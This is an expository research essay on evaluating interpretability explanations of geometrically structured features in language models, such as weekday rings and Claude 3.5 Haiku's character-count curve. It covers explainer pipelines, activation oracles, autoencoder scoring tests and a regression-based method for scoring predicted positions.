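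Even spacing is an assumption in both texts. If the measured angles are unevenly spaced, the explanation should list them. A simulator can predict coordinates from either version, and researchers can score those predictions by regression.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Weekdays are an easy case because we know in advance which quantity to look for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to discover the quantity. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break the lines of fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, with no indication of how long each one is on the page. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should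 start a new line.

They removed the line breaks from varied prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. It tracks the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token.

Gurnee and colleagues first found this count through individual latents. They used a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works across several layers. Ten of its latents cover the character count in overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. At most counts, two latents are active at once.

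To see the curve, they averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In the first three, the curve resembles a helix, and in the other three it twists in a more complicated way. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. A straight-line fit to the activations also predicted the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear prediction does not show that the model stores a quantity along a line.

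In this description, the point on the curve nearest the activation gives the model's estimate of the count, and the activation's length within the six dimensions reflects the model's confidence. The estimate is approximate, and classifiers trained to read off the count were typically off by five characters.

The curve twists because the model has to keep 150 values apart in only a few dimensions. Along a single direction, neighbouring counts would be too close together unless the largest ones had enormous activations, and a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. Folding the curve into six dimensions keeps neighbours distinguishable, but as two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Straight-line distance therefore doesn't grow steadily with the difference in count, so an explanation has to describe order along the curve.

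Two interventions showed that the model uses these dimensions. Removing them made its predictions worse, mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when confined to the six dimensions.

To predict a line break, the model also needs the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the tokens that end lines. It compares the width with the current character count using attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head selects earlier tokens by matching a vector computed from each of them against a vector computed from the current token. Certain heads align the two curves so that each count matches a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the last line break when the count is just short of the width.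 One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several with different offsets together distinguish all the relevant values.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given a random token that came before a line break and a random token that didn't, it ranked the first higher 91% of the time.

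Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in two ways. In the first, the count is a pattern of activity over ten latents, and the computation is a network in which latents excite or inhibit one another. In the second, the count is a position on a single curve, and the computation twists that curve and compares it with another. The two descriptions agree apart from reconstruction error. The researchers find the geometric one simpler when someone can name the quantity, but they needed the latents to discover it. Their initial attempts to find the geometry directly failed, partly because they had not yet separated the character count from the line width.

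Crosscoders of different sizes covered this curve with very similar ranges, so the ever finer tiling that Michaud and colleagues considered did not occur here.

An ordinary label for this feature might be "line-wrapped text". A parameterized explanation, again constructed but with figures from the study, could read:

> The feature is active on most tokens of running text. Its position on the curve tracks the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token. Counts from 1 to 150 lie in order along a twisting curve in six dimensions. The position is accurate to about five characters and less precise at high counts. A line break returns the position to the start, but the scale does not wrap around, so 150 does not lie next to 1. The examples are prose with line widths from 15 to 150. The topic, word choice and line width should not change the position.

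This curve has no simple formula, so the simulator would also need the measured coordinates of some reference counts, perhaps every tenth one, and would have to interpolate between them.

The last sentence of the explanation is probably too strong. Of three latents active at about 20 to 45 characters, one responded at all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the limit. Gurnee and colleagues also inserted the characters "@@", which mark sections in listings of code changes, into the 50-character example without changing the line's length. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model predicted the line break less well. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly related to code. A more careful version would limit the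 claim to ordinary prose and mention these exceptions.

### Getting the explanation from a model

Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activate them. The differences became clear only on synthetic text in which they controlled the count. An explainer model that sees a few strongly activating passages has much the same difficulty.

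Common pipelines show the explainer very few such passages. When Boggust, Ren and colleagues compared three methods in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), they gave the explainer a latent's top five, ten or twenty examples.

To cover every position on a ring, we can divide it into equal arcs and draw the same number of passages from each. For a curve of unknown shape, we can rescale the activation vectors to the same length, cluster them and sample evenly from the clusters. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) samples more broadly than usual, drawing 1,000 passages from across the top 1% of activations. These passages vary in activation strength but may not cover every position on the curve.

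The explainer's input must also include each passage's position. We can give coordinates, such as an angle rounded to the nearest ten degrees, or list each passage's nearest neighbours. Neighbour lists don't depend on the arbitrary axes, but coordinates also show the spacing. With either format, the explainer may write "in calendar order" from prior knowledge of the calendar rather than from the data. To test for this, we can shuffle the coordinates among the passages. If the explainer still reports calendar order, its explanation is not evidence about the ring.

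Asking for several hypotheses lowers the chance of settling for the obvious one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that uses several hypotheses to explain single latents. For each hypothesis, the system writes 12 passages that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and revises the hypothesis based on its failures. For one latent, it replaced "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" with a description of informal French in the same setting.

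Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the model that wrote it. This is weaker evidence for revision than it appears, because each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five hypotheses were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The French example is more convincing because the original label left out the language.

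Competing hypotheses about position should predict different layouts. For example, the days of the week might form a ring, a line from Monday to Sunday, or two clusters, one for working days and one for the weekend. Monday and Sunday would be neighbours on the ring but at opposite ends of the line.

Tiblias and colleagues turn such hypotheses into numbers. They rescale the quantity to a value $y$ between 0 and 1 and write down the distance that each shape implies between two inputs. For a line it is $|y_i - y_j|$. For a circle it is

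$$d_{ij} = 2 \sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1 - \delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|$$

They then fit a linear map $W$ that makes the distances between activations match $d_{ij}$ as closely as possible, and measure the remaining mismatch, called stress, on held-out inputs:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big( \lVert W x_i - W x_j \rVert - d_{ij} \big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The shape with the lowest stress is the best candidate. The researchers compared seven shapes, including circles, semicircles, logarithmic lines and clusters, on dates, times of day, durations and other temporal quantities. Calendar dates formed a clear circle. The researchers warn that different shapes often have similar scores, and accept the best one only if its score differs significantly from all the others.

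With only seven weekdays, a flexible linear map might fit a line just as well as a ring, even when tested on held-out sentences about the same days. As with the fitted plot of the months, it would be better to hold out whole days, and also to fit the map only within the group's few dimensions.

### Prose, structured languages and lists of concepts

Free prose can express every part of a parameterized explanation, but the explainer may leave some out. Structured languages restrict what the explainer can write, which makes descriptions shorter and easier to compare. However, they may not be able to express order.

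The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues are patterns built from three elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches the forms of a word, and a field matches a category of meaning. Writers can put elements in sequence, list alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. In automated tests, these patterns were about as accurate as prose, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two prose methods. When given different samples of a latent's examples, the explainer produced the same pattern 33.6% of the time, while the prose methods repeated their explanations 12.2% and 0% of the time.

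In one of their examples, they describe a latent for weekdays as `[:field days of the week:]`. This matches all seven names but assigns no position to any of them. Listing the days as alternatives wouldn't help, because a pattern that matches Monday or Tuesday means the same thing in either order. A sequence does have an order, but it is the order of words in a text, so "Monday" followed by "Tuesday" would match only passages where the two words appear together. The language therefore can't express that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or that Sunday leads back to Monday.

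Boggust and colleagues expect the semantic regex language to grow, and a small addition would be enough for simple rings. A regex could specify when the feature is active, followed by a field for the quantity, an ordered list of its values and a note on whether the list wraps around. But even the regex for when a feature is active can be too terse. Their weekday latent responded best to day names in full sentences, and people who saw only the regex often wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated it. A longer prose description prompted them to write phrases that activated it more strongly.

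Multi-concept descriptions address a different problem, which is that a neuron or latent can respond to several unrelated things. PRISM, from Kopf and colleagues, sorts the passages that activate a unit into five clusters by meaning, and a language model labels each cluster. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels separated matching text from random text with an average score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.64 for an older single-label method. Taking the best of five favours PRISM, whose average over all five labels was 0.65. On the latents of two autoencoders, even PRISM's best label did no better than another method's single description.

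PRISM would produce an unordered list of labels for the weekday ring. It might not even separate the days, because sentences about Monday deliveries and Friday deliveries have similar meanings and could share a cluster. Clustering by position in the group's subspace would fix this and give one label per stretch of the ring. We would still have to add the order of the clusters and whether the last one is next to the first. Kopf and colleagues also score how varied a unit's labels are, but this doesn't detect a ring either, because "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are similar labels and would score like a single concept.

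### Models that put activations directly into words

A newer approach gives a language model an activation vector as part of its input, instead of example passages, and has the model describe the vector in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains such a model, called an oracle, to answer questions about activations. The researcher writes a prompt with placeholder tokens, and the method adds the activations to the oracle's own internal vectors at those tokens. The researcher could ask, "Which day of the week is this about?"

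Natural language autoencoders explain an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from that text alone. They use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. Their trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

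This objective somewhat encourages the verbalizer to mention position, because Tuesday and Thursday have different vectors. But a ring may account for only a small part of an activation, so an explanation that gets the day wrong could still allow a fairly good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and a text about a historical dynasty could lead the verbalizer to name a king the text never mentions. The equivalent for weekdays would be to report correctly that the activation concerns a day but name the wrong one.

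Published evaluations do not seem to test position on a ring or curve. The closest tests cover numbers and ordered categories. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle to read the upcoming answer from the model's activations. The oracle kept replying "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They caution that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's other possible answers, which they did not check.

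Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, obtained better results with coarser quantities. They sorted blog authors into three age groups and books from 1700 to 1920 into three periods. For almost every wording of the question, the model Qwen3-8B identified the group more accurately from verbalized activations than from the original text. This shows that the verbalizations carry information about ordered quantities, but not that they preserve the order, because accuracy treats placing a book one period away and two periods away as equally wrong. Longer training reduced accuracy on the historical periods, even as reconstruction improved.

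*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests word analogies, in which the difference between two vectors represents the relation between two words. Success on these analogies would not carry over to a ring, because steps with the same meaning can point in different directions. On an evenly spaced weekday ring, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions.

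Even a correct "Tuesday" might not come from the ring. The activation on the word "Tuesday" also contains other traces of that word, and a verbalizer could get the right answer by recovering the word from those traces. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. A text can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related result by Chalnev, whose verbalizer produced texts that could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

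*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about a verbalizer's claims that a model believes it is being tested. If these claims become more common when researchers make a prompt look artificial, the verbalizer may be responding to the artificial look rather than to a belief. A fair test of the weekday ring would therefore change only the activation's position on the ring, from Tuesday to Thursday. If the description still mentions Tuesday, the verbalizer is relying on something other than the ring.

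For this test, scoring each of the seven weekdays as a candidate answer may work better than asking the oracle for free text. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways of reading a hidden word from four oracles. When they could list the possible answers in advance, scoring each candidate was the most accurate method for every oracle. The weekday scores would also show whether the second-best answer is a neighbouring day, as we would expect if the oracle is reading the ring.

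Repeated sampling helps when nobody can list the candidates. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's answers to a secret-word task were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy was 94.3% in the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, but those made up only 19.4% of all cases.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed the directions of single latents to a verbalizer and sometimes got passable labels. They call this unscientific and can't explain why it works. A natural extension would be to feed in points from all around a days-of-the-week ring and check whether the resulting texts name the days in order. That would produce labels with known positions, but someone would still have to turn them into a rule.

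### Lists that pose as rules, and rules that go too far

An explanation can sound like a rule when it only lists values. For example, "Position depends on the day, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51 and Wednesday at 103" gives the reader three positions and no way to place a fourth day. A complete list of the seven days is usable, as long as the explanation presents it as a list. For the character count, thirty example positions don't determine where 73 belongs unless the explanation also specifies that counts run in order along the curve and that the simulator should interpolate.

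To test whether an explanation gives a rule or only lists where each value falls, we can withhold a value from the explainer. If we leave out all passages about Thursday, a real rule should still place Thursday between Wednesday and Friday. We then have to check that placement against the measured activations for Thursday, since any language model could infer it from the calendar.

The opposite fault is a rule that is broader than its evidence. An explainer that sees seven day names might conclude that a group "tracks cyclical time", which would also cover hours, seasons and the phases of the moon. *SAEExplainer* (2026) identifies over-generalization as a widespread problem in methods that write a label in one pass and never check it. Explanations in structured languages can also be too broad. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a latent that is active on famous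 musicians such as Taylor Swift. This label wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would activate the latent strongly.

A broad rule can also correctly predict whether a feature is present but misplace the input on the curve. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 group for days, months, years and seasons relates to time in general, but a single "point in the cycle" can't describe positions in all four families. The explanation would need a separate quantity and map for each family, and each map should cover only measured values.

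## What a standard interpretability score misses

A parameterized explanation of the weekday ring would get the same detection score as the plain label "names of weekdays", because detection tests only whether a weekday is present. Comparisons between whole autoencoders have the same problem, since keeping the seven days together in a group doesn't raise an autoencoder's score. When Dalili and Mahdavi compared autoencoders on GPT-2, their groups scored lower on the presence test but much higher on a test of which weekday or month was present.

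### Two tests of the same autoencoders

The comparison covers four autoencoders for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 directions and trained on 300 million tokens of web text. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka are single-direction designs that differ in how they select and organise their active latents. Each has a target of about 120 active latents per token. The fourth, the subspace-aware autoencoder, uses 20 active groups of six directions per token, or 120 active directions.

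For the presence score, Dalili and Mahdavi used the default SAEBench detection test of Karvonen and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. They tested each unit, either one latent or one whole group, on 14 held-out passages. Ten were random, two came from the top of the activation range, and two were sampled with more weight on strong activations. They measured a group's activity as the length of its contribution to the reconstruction. Averaged over 1,000 units, the judge's accuracy was 83.2% for the groups, 86.3% for TopK, 87.7% for BatchTopK and 88.4% for Matryoshka.

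In the second test, which involves no explanations, Dalili and Mahdavi collected examples of ten families of words, including weekdays, months, colours, countries and animals. For each family, they selected the units that best separated its words from other text, using at most six directions, which meant one group or up to six latents. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the family member, such as "Tuesday", from the selected units' activation values. It was right on 86.2% of held-out examples with the groups and 68.9% with BatchTopK, the best of the other three.

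Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group that combines several related values may be harder to capture in a single description, so better member prediction does not necessarily lead to a higher presence score. Their group for days, months, years and seasons fits this explanation because a judge given the label "names of weekdays" would wrongly expect it to be inactive in a passage about October. One way to test this is to check whether the most varied groups have the lowest presence scores.

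The two results come from different units, though. The presence score is an average over units from the whole autoencoder, most of them probably unrelated to the ten families. Member prediction uses only the best group for each family. The average could be 83.2% even if the weekday group had a perfect presence score.

Member prediction also measures information in the coordinates, not the quality of any text. The classifier learns from labelled examples which coordinates go with Tuesday, without needing a description of how the days are arranged. High accuracy doesn't imply a ring, or any other orderly arrangement, because a linear classifier in six dimensions can separate seven points in almost any positions.

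The selection rule probably lowers the result for single latents. To qualify, a unit had to be active on at least half of a family's examples. If the seven days are about equally common, a latent that is active only on "Monday" can't qualify. An autoencoder with one perfect latent per day would encode the day completely, but the test would exclude all seven. The 68.9% therefore measures how much the latents for a whole family reveal about its members, which may be much less than the full autoencoder contains. With a budget of 24 directions, the results were closer, at 94.8% against 86.7%.

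The lead also depends on how many directions are active. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the test on autoencoders half the size, with these results:

| Active directions per token | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, budget of 6 | 69.2% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| Best single-direction design, budget of 6 | 52.7% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.8% |
| Groups, budget of 24 | 69.7% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
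| Best single-direction design, budget of 24 | 52.7% | 76.9% | 84.5% | 81.3% |

The groups lead in every column, but at 240 active directions and the smaller budget, the difference is only about two points.

The groups also reconstruct the activations less accurately. Dalili and Mahdavi measured this by feeding the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and checking how well it still predicted the next token. On their scale, the original activations score 100% and replacing them with zeros scores 0%. The groups scored 98.7%, and the other designs 99.6% or 99.7%. All of these scores are high, but the groups fall short of 100% by three to four times as much as the other designs.

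### How much a presence label leaves out

We can put a number on what "names of weekdays" fails to convey. Suppose that the ring is active on exactly the day names and that all seven are equally common. Writing $A$ for whether the ring is active and $D$ for the day, the uncertainty about the day, given that the ring is active, is

$$H(D \mid A = 1) = \log_2 7 \approx 2.8 \text{ bits}$$

where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The label leaves out this much at every occurrence, however well it predicts presence. For twelve equally common months, the figure is about 3.6 bits. It is lower if some members are more common than others.

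The total uncertainty about a passage, counting both presence and position, is

$$H(A, D) = H(A) + P(A = 1)\, H(D \mid A = 1)$$

If four of the 14 passages in a SAEBench test activate the ring, the first term is 0.86 bits and the second is 0.80. A label that predicts presence perfectly scores 100%, even though it accounts for only about half of the total 1.66 bits. In ordinary text, where day names are rare, presence makes up a larger share of the total, but the label still leaves out 2.8 bits whenever the ring is active.

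The member-prediction result indicates how much of this information a group can hold. If the classifier's error rate on seven equally common days is $e$, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information in the coordinates:

$$I \ge \log_2 7 - h(e) - e \log_2 6$$

Here $h(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given answer is wrong. If the average accuracy of 86.2% held for weekdays, the coordinates would carry at least 1.9 of the 2.8 bits. The presence score discards all of this information because it first reduces the group's activation vector to its length.

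### Seven accurate labels without an order

Accurate labels for seven single latents, "Monday" to "Sunday", identify the day completely but don't describe how the days are arranged. Seven items can lie around a ring in $6!/2 = 360$ different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and the labels are compatible with all of them. Specifying the right order takes about 8.5 bits, once for the whole feature rather than at every occurrence.

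A reader who sees separate labels for the weekdays would guess that they are arranged in calendar order, and would probably be right, but with separate labels for a dozen emotions the reader has no familiar order to go by.

Averaging over units favours the separate latents, since seven easily labelled latents add seven high scores and a group adds only one. This may partly explain why scores tend to rise with autoencoder size. Karvonen and colleagues found this in all seven designs they tested as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Over the same range, most designs got worse at keeping a concept in one place. Dalili and Mahdavi matched their autoencoders by the number of directions, so the subspace-aware one had only a sixth as many units as the others. That alone could account for some of its lower score.

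Random passages also make the test easy for a vague label. If the "Monday" latent were labeled "names of weekdays", the judge would err only on passages that mention another day, and ten random passages seldom include one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder passages per latent, in which the latent is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. For the "Monday" latent, these could include passages about Tuesday and Sunday, and the vague label would fail on them. This doesn't work for a group of latents. The weekday group is active on all seven days, so passages about other days are not negative examples.

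Even with better passages, scoring one latent at a time can't reveal problems in how latents relate to each other. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a pair of latents in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", and the other was active only on "state". Each had a faithful explanation, and an expert noticed the arbitrary boundary between them only when reading their examples side by side.

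### How far to trust a gap of three to five points

The gap between the groups and the other designs is 3.1 to 5.2 points. Dalili and Mahdavi ran the evaluation with three random seeds, and the results for each autoencoder had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so luck in choosing units and passages is unlikely to explain the gap. The seeds changed only the evaluation, so the spread does not show how much retraining the autoencoders would change the result.

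A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on the ten random passages, or 71% of the time. The gap looks larger if we rescale the scores so that this strategy scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The groups then get 41, and the other designs get 52 to 59.

This baseline depends on the mix of passages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports using the SAEBench pipeline, but lists two top passages, ten weighted towards strong activations and two random ones. With that mix, always answering "active" would score 86%, more than the groups' 83.2%. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, even though they have the same name.

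The score of a single unit is much less certain than the average. With 14 passages, one wrong answer changes it by seven points, which is more than the entire gap. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how well the scores of individual latents hold up when researchers change the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model or the wording of the explanation. They used the intraclass correlation,

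$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

which is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and the researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor.

Detection was the most stable of the four metrics tested. When the explainer model changed, its ICC was 0.75 for one language model and 0.85 for the other. But when only the random draw changed, the values were 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. Someone who picked the weekday group for its high score on one draw might not pick it on the next.

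Averages were steadier, with one model's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. That range is about the size of the smaller gaps between the groups and the other designs, although this version of detection does not measure accuracy in the same way as SAEBench. Dalili and Mahdavi used the same corpus, judge and procedure for all four autoencoders, and a change that raised or lowered every score equally would not change the gap.

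The gap is in doubt only if some choice favours one kind of unit over another, and there are signs that this happens. With everything else fixed, van der Ben and colleagues found a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between Matryoshka and standard autoencoders on simulation, but only 0.01 on fuzzing. The groups might therefore rank differently under another metric. The study did not test groups, and it used a single scorer model and at most 267 latents per condition, so its results don't show how groups would rank.

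It is also unclear how much a difference of a few points matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.88, only two points below the fully trained one. This was a single run on 200 latents, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, score similarly to those trained on real models. If such large differences in what was learned can change the score so little, a gap of three to five points could reflect an important difference or a trivial one.

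The score also predicts practical usefulness only weakly. Wang and colleagues compared 90 autoencoders on their presence scores and on steering, which means amplifying a latent to change what the model writes. The rank correlation was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they considered only the latents with the strongest effect on the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared.

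### High scores for latents that fail other checks

Kim and colleagues asked three experts to diagnose 16,384 latents using an interactive system. The experts concluded that 45% to 51% of the latents had faithful explanations. These percentages are rough because each expert gave a final verdict on only about a hundred latents, and a classifier extended these to the rest, often inaccurately.

The researchers also tried a rule based only on scores. Of the latents that activated on passages with no common pattern, it labelled 58% as well explained and correctly labelled only 10% as noisy. The experts correctly labelled 67% to 87% of them as noisy. The rule was lenient, since it accepted an average score of 0.35 on scales where random guessing earns 0.5, and a stricter one might do better. The comparison also depends partly on the judgment of a language model and one of the researchers, who produced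 the 233 reference labels.

Latents can be coherent even when their scores are unreliable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to find the one passage in a set that did not activate a latent, without seeing an explanation of it. When the other passages came from the top tenth of the latent's activation range, people were right 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so they could often see what those passages had in common.

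A latent can also have a clear theme but be inactive on much of the text that fits that theme. The standard test rarely catches this, because it takes its positive examples only from text already known to activate the latent. To measure the problem directly, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating examples of a latent, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent.

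Most of the 1,347 latents with presence scores of at least 0.9 responded to new, similar texts, but 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of them, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. These failures do not seem to come from flaws in the new texts. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating texts. The true failure rate may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples.

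They matched the new texts to examples instead of a written description, so that a faulty explanation wouldn't be mistaken for a faulty latent. Adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. *SAEExplainer* tests the description by generating texts that should activate the latent and neutral texts that should not. The description passes if the first set has a higher average activation. This test is easy to pass, since a description could succeed even if the latent responds to only one matching text in ten.

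For a group, researchers should report this kind of sensitivity separately for each member, such as each day of the week. If the weekday group responded to every day except Saturday, it would still respond to 86% of new texts spread evenly over the week. Its presence score could also be perfect, because the active passages would never be about Saturday alone and the random passages would rarely mention Saturday.

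## Scoring predicted positions by regression

A position score measures how well a simulator that has read an explanation can predict where an active feature lies on new text. One way to compute it is to turn the simulator's predictions into coordinates and use regression to measure how much of the variation in the activations those coordinates account for. Several published methods include parts of this procedure, but they test labels that researchers chose rather than explanations that a simulator reads.

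### From a text to a predicted position

The researcher needs three separate sets of texts: one for writing the explanation, one for fitting the alignment and one for measuring the error. The feature should be active on every text in the last two sets, because mistakes about whether it is active belong in the presence score.

The measured positions come from the group's activations. Context can shift the whole ring, so the researcher first subtracts the average activation over versions of a sentence that differ only in the day, as in *Spokes, not a Ring*. The researcher then picks two axes for the ring, such as two principal components, without using the day labels.

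The simulator receives the explanation and one held-out text with the relevant token marked, and it returns a value $\hat q$, such as 2 for Wednesday. A program applies the explanation's map $g$ to get a point $u = g(\hat q)$. For an evenly spaced ring of days, the coordinates of $u$ are the cosine and sine of $2\pi\hat q/7$. If the explanation lists unevenly spaced angles, the program uses those instead. For a curve without a formula, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it interpolates between the reference coordinates in the explanation. If two days are plausible, the simulator can give a probability for each, and the program averages the two points.

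The predicted points then need an alignment, because the group's axes are arbitrary:

$$\hat m_n = s\,Q\,u_n + c$$

Here $u_n$ is the predicted point for text $n$, $Q$ is a rotation that may include a reflection, $s$ is a scale factor and $c$ is a shift. The researcher chooses $Q$, $s$ and $c$ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the measured positions $m_n$ on the second set of texts, then applies them unchanged to the third. In a plane, this alignment has four free numbers (an angle, a scale factor and the two coordinates of the shift) plus the choice of whether to reflect.

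The target is the measured position of the activation, not the day named in the text. Any capable language model can read "Wednesday" and answer 2, so for weekdays the score depends almost entirely on whether the activations lie in the order the explanation gives. For the character count, the simulator could also miscount, which would lower the score even if the explanation were perfect. Rerunning the test with the true values in place of the simulator's separates the simulator's mistakes from errors in the explanation.

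### Measuring the error

An ordinary regression on the day numbers breaks down at the end of the week. Sunday is 6 and Monday is 0, so they are six apart on paper but only one step apart on the ring. With squared errors, confusing Sunday with Monday would cost 36 times as much as confusing Monday with Tuesday. Coordinates on a circle avoid this problem, and we can score them with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert m_n - \hat m_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert m_n - \bar m \rVert^2}$$

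where $\bar m$ is the average measured position. A score of 1 means that every prediction is exact. Predicting the average position for every text scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

The mean circular error is easier to read because it is in days. If $q_n$ is the measured angle converted to a position between 0 and $P$, where $P$ is the number of steps in a full turn, then

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \min\big(|q_n - \hat q_n|,\ P - |q_n - \hat q_n|\big)$$

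For weekdays, a random guess is equally likely to be off by 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 or 3 days, so its average error is 12/7, or about 1.71 days.

A circular correlation measures whether predicted and measured angles change together, whatever the starting point. Some versions need the average angle, which an evenly filled ring does not have. Fisher and Lee's version avoids this by comparing pairs of texts:

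$$r_c = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,\sin(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} \sin^2(\theta_i - \theta_j)}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j} \sin^2(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a measured angle and $\hat\theta$ is a predicted one. The table gives the scores of six imaginary simulators on a perfect unit circle where every day is equally common. The mean error is calculated before alignment.

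| Predictions | Mean circular error (days) | $R^2$ before alignment | $R^2$ after alignment | Circular correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always one day late | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Right order, reversed direction | 1.71 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 80% correct, the rest one day off | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 80% correct, the rest three days off | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
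| Random guesses | 1.71 | −1 | about 0 | about 0 |

The fourth and fifth simulators name the right day equally often, so plain accuracy would not distinguish them. The regression score does, because it penalizes near misses much less than distant ones.

The second row shows why researchers have to report what the alignment may change. On a unit circle, predictions that are all off by the angle $\delta$ have an $R^2$ of $2\cos\delta - 1$, which is 0.25 for an error of one day, or 51 degrees. Rotating the predictions by that angle raises the score to 1. This is correct if the only disagreement is about where the ring starts, which is a convention. But a simulator that misreads every date by one day also scores 1 after the rotation. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by fitting the alignment with the true days and then applying it to the simulator's predictions. This removes the arbitrary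 starting angle, while the misreading still lowers the score by 0.75.

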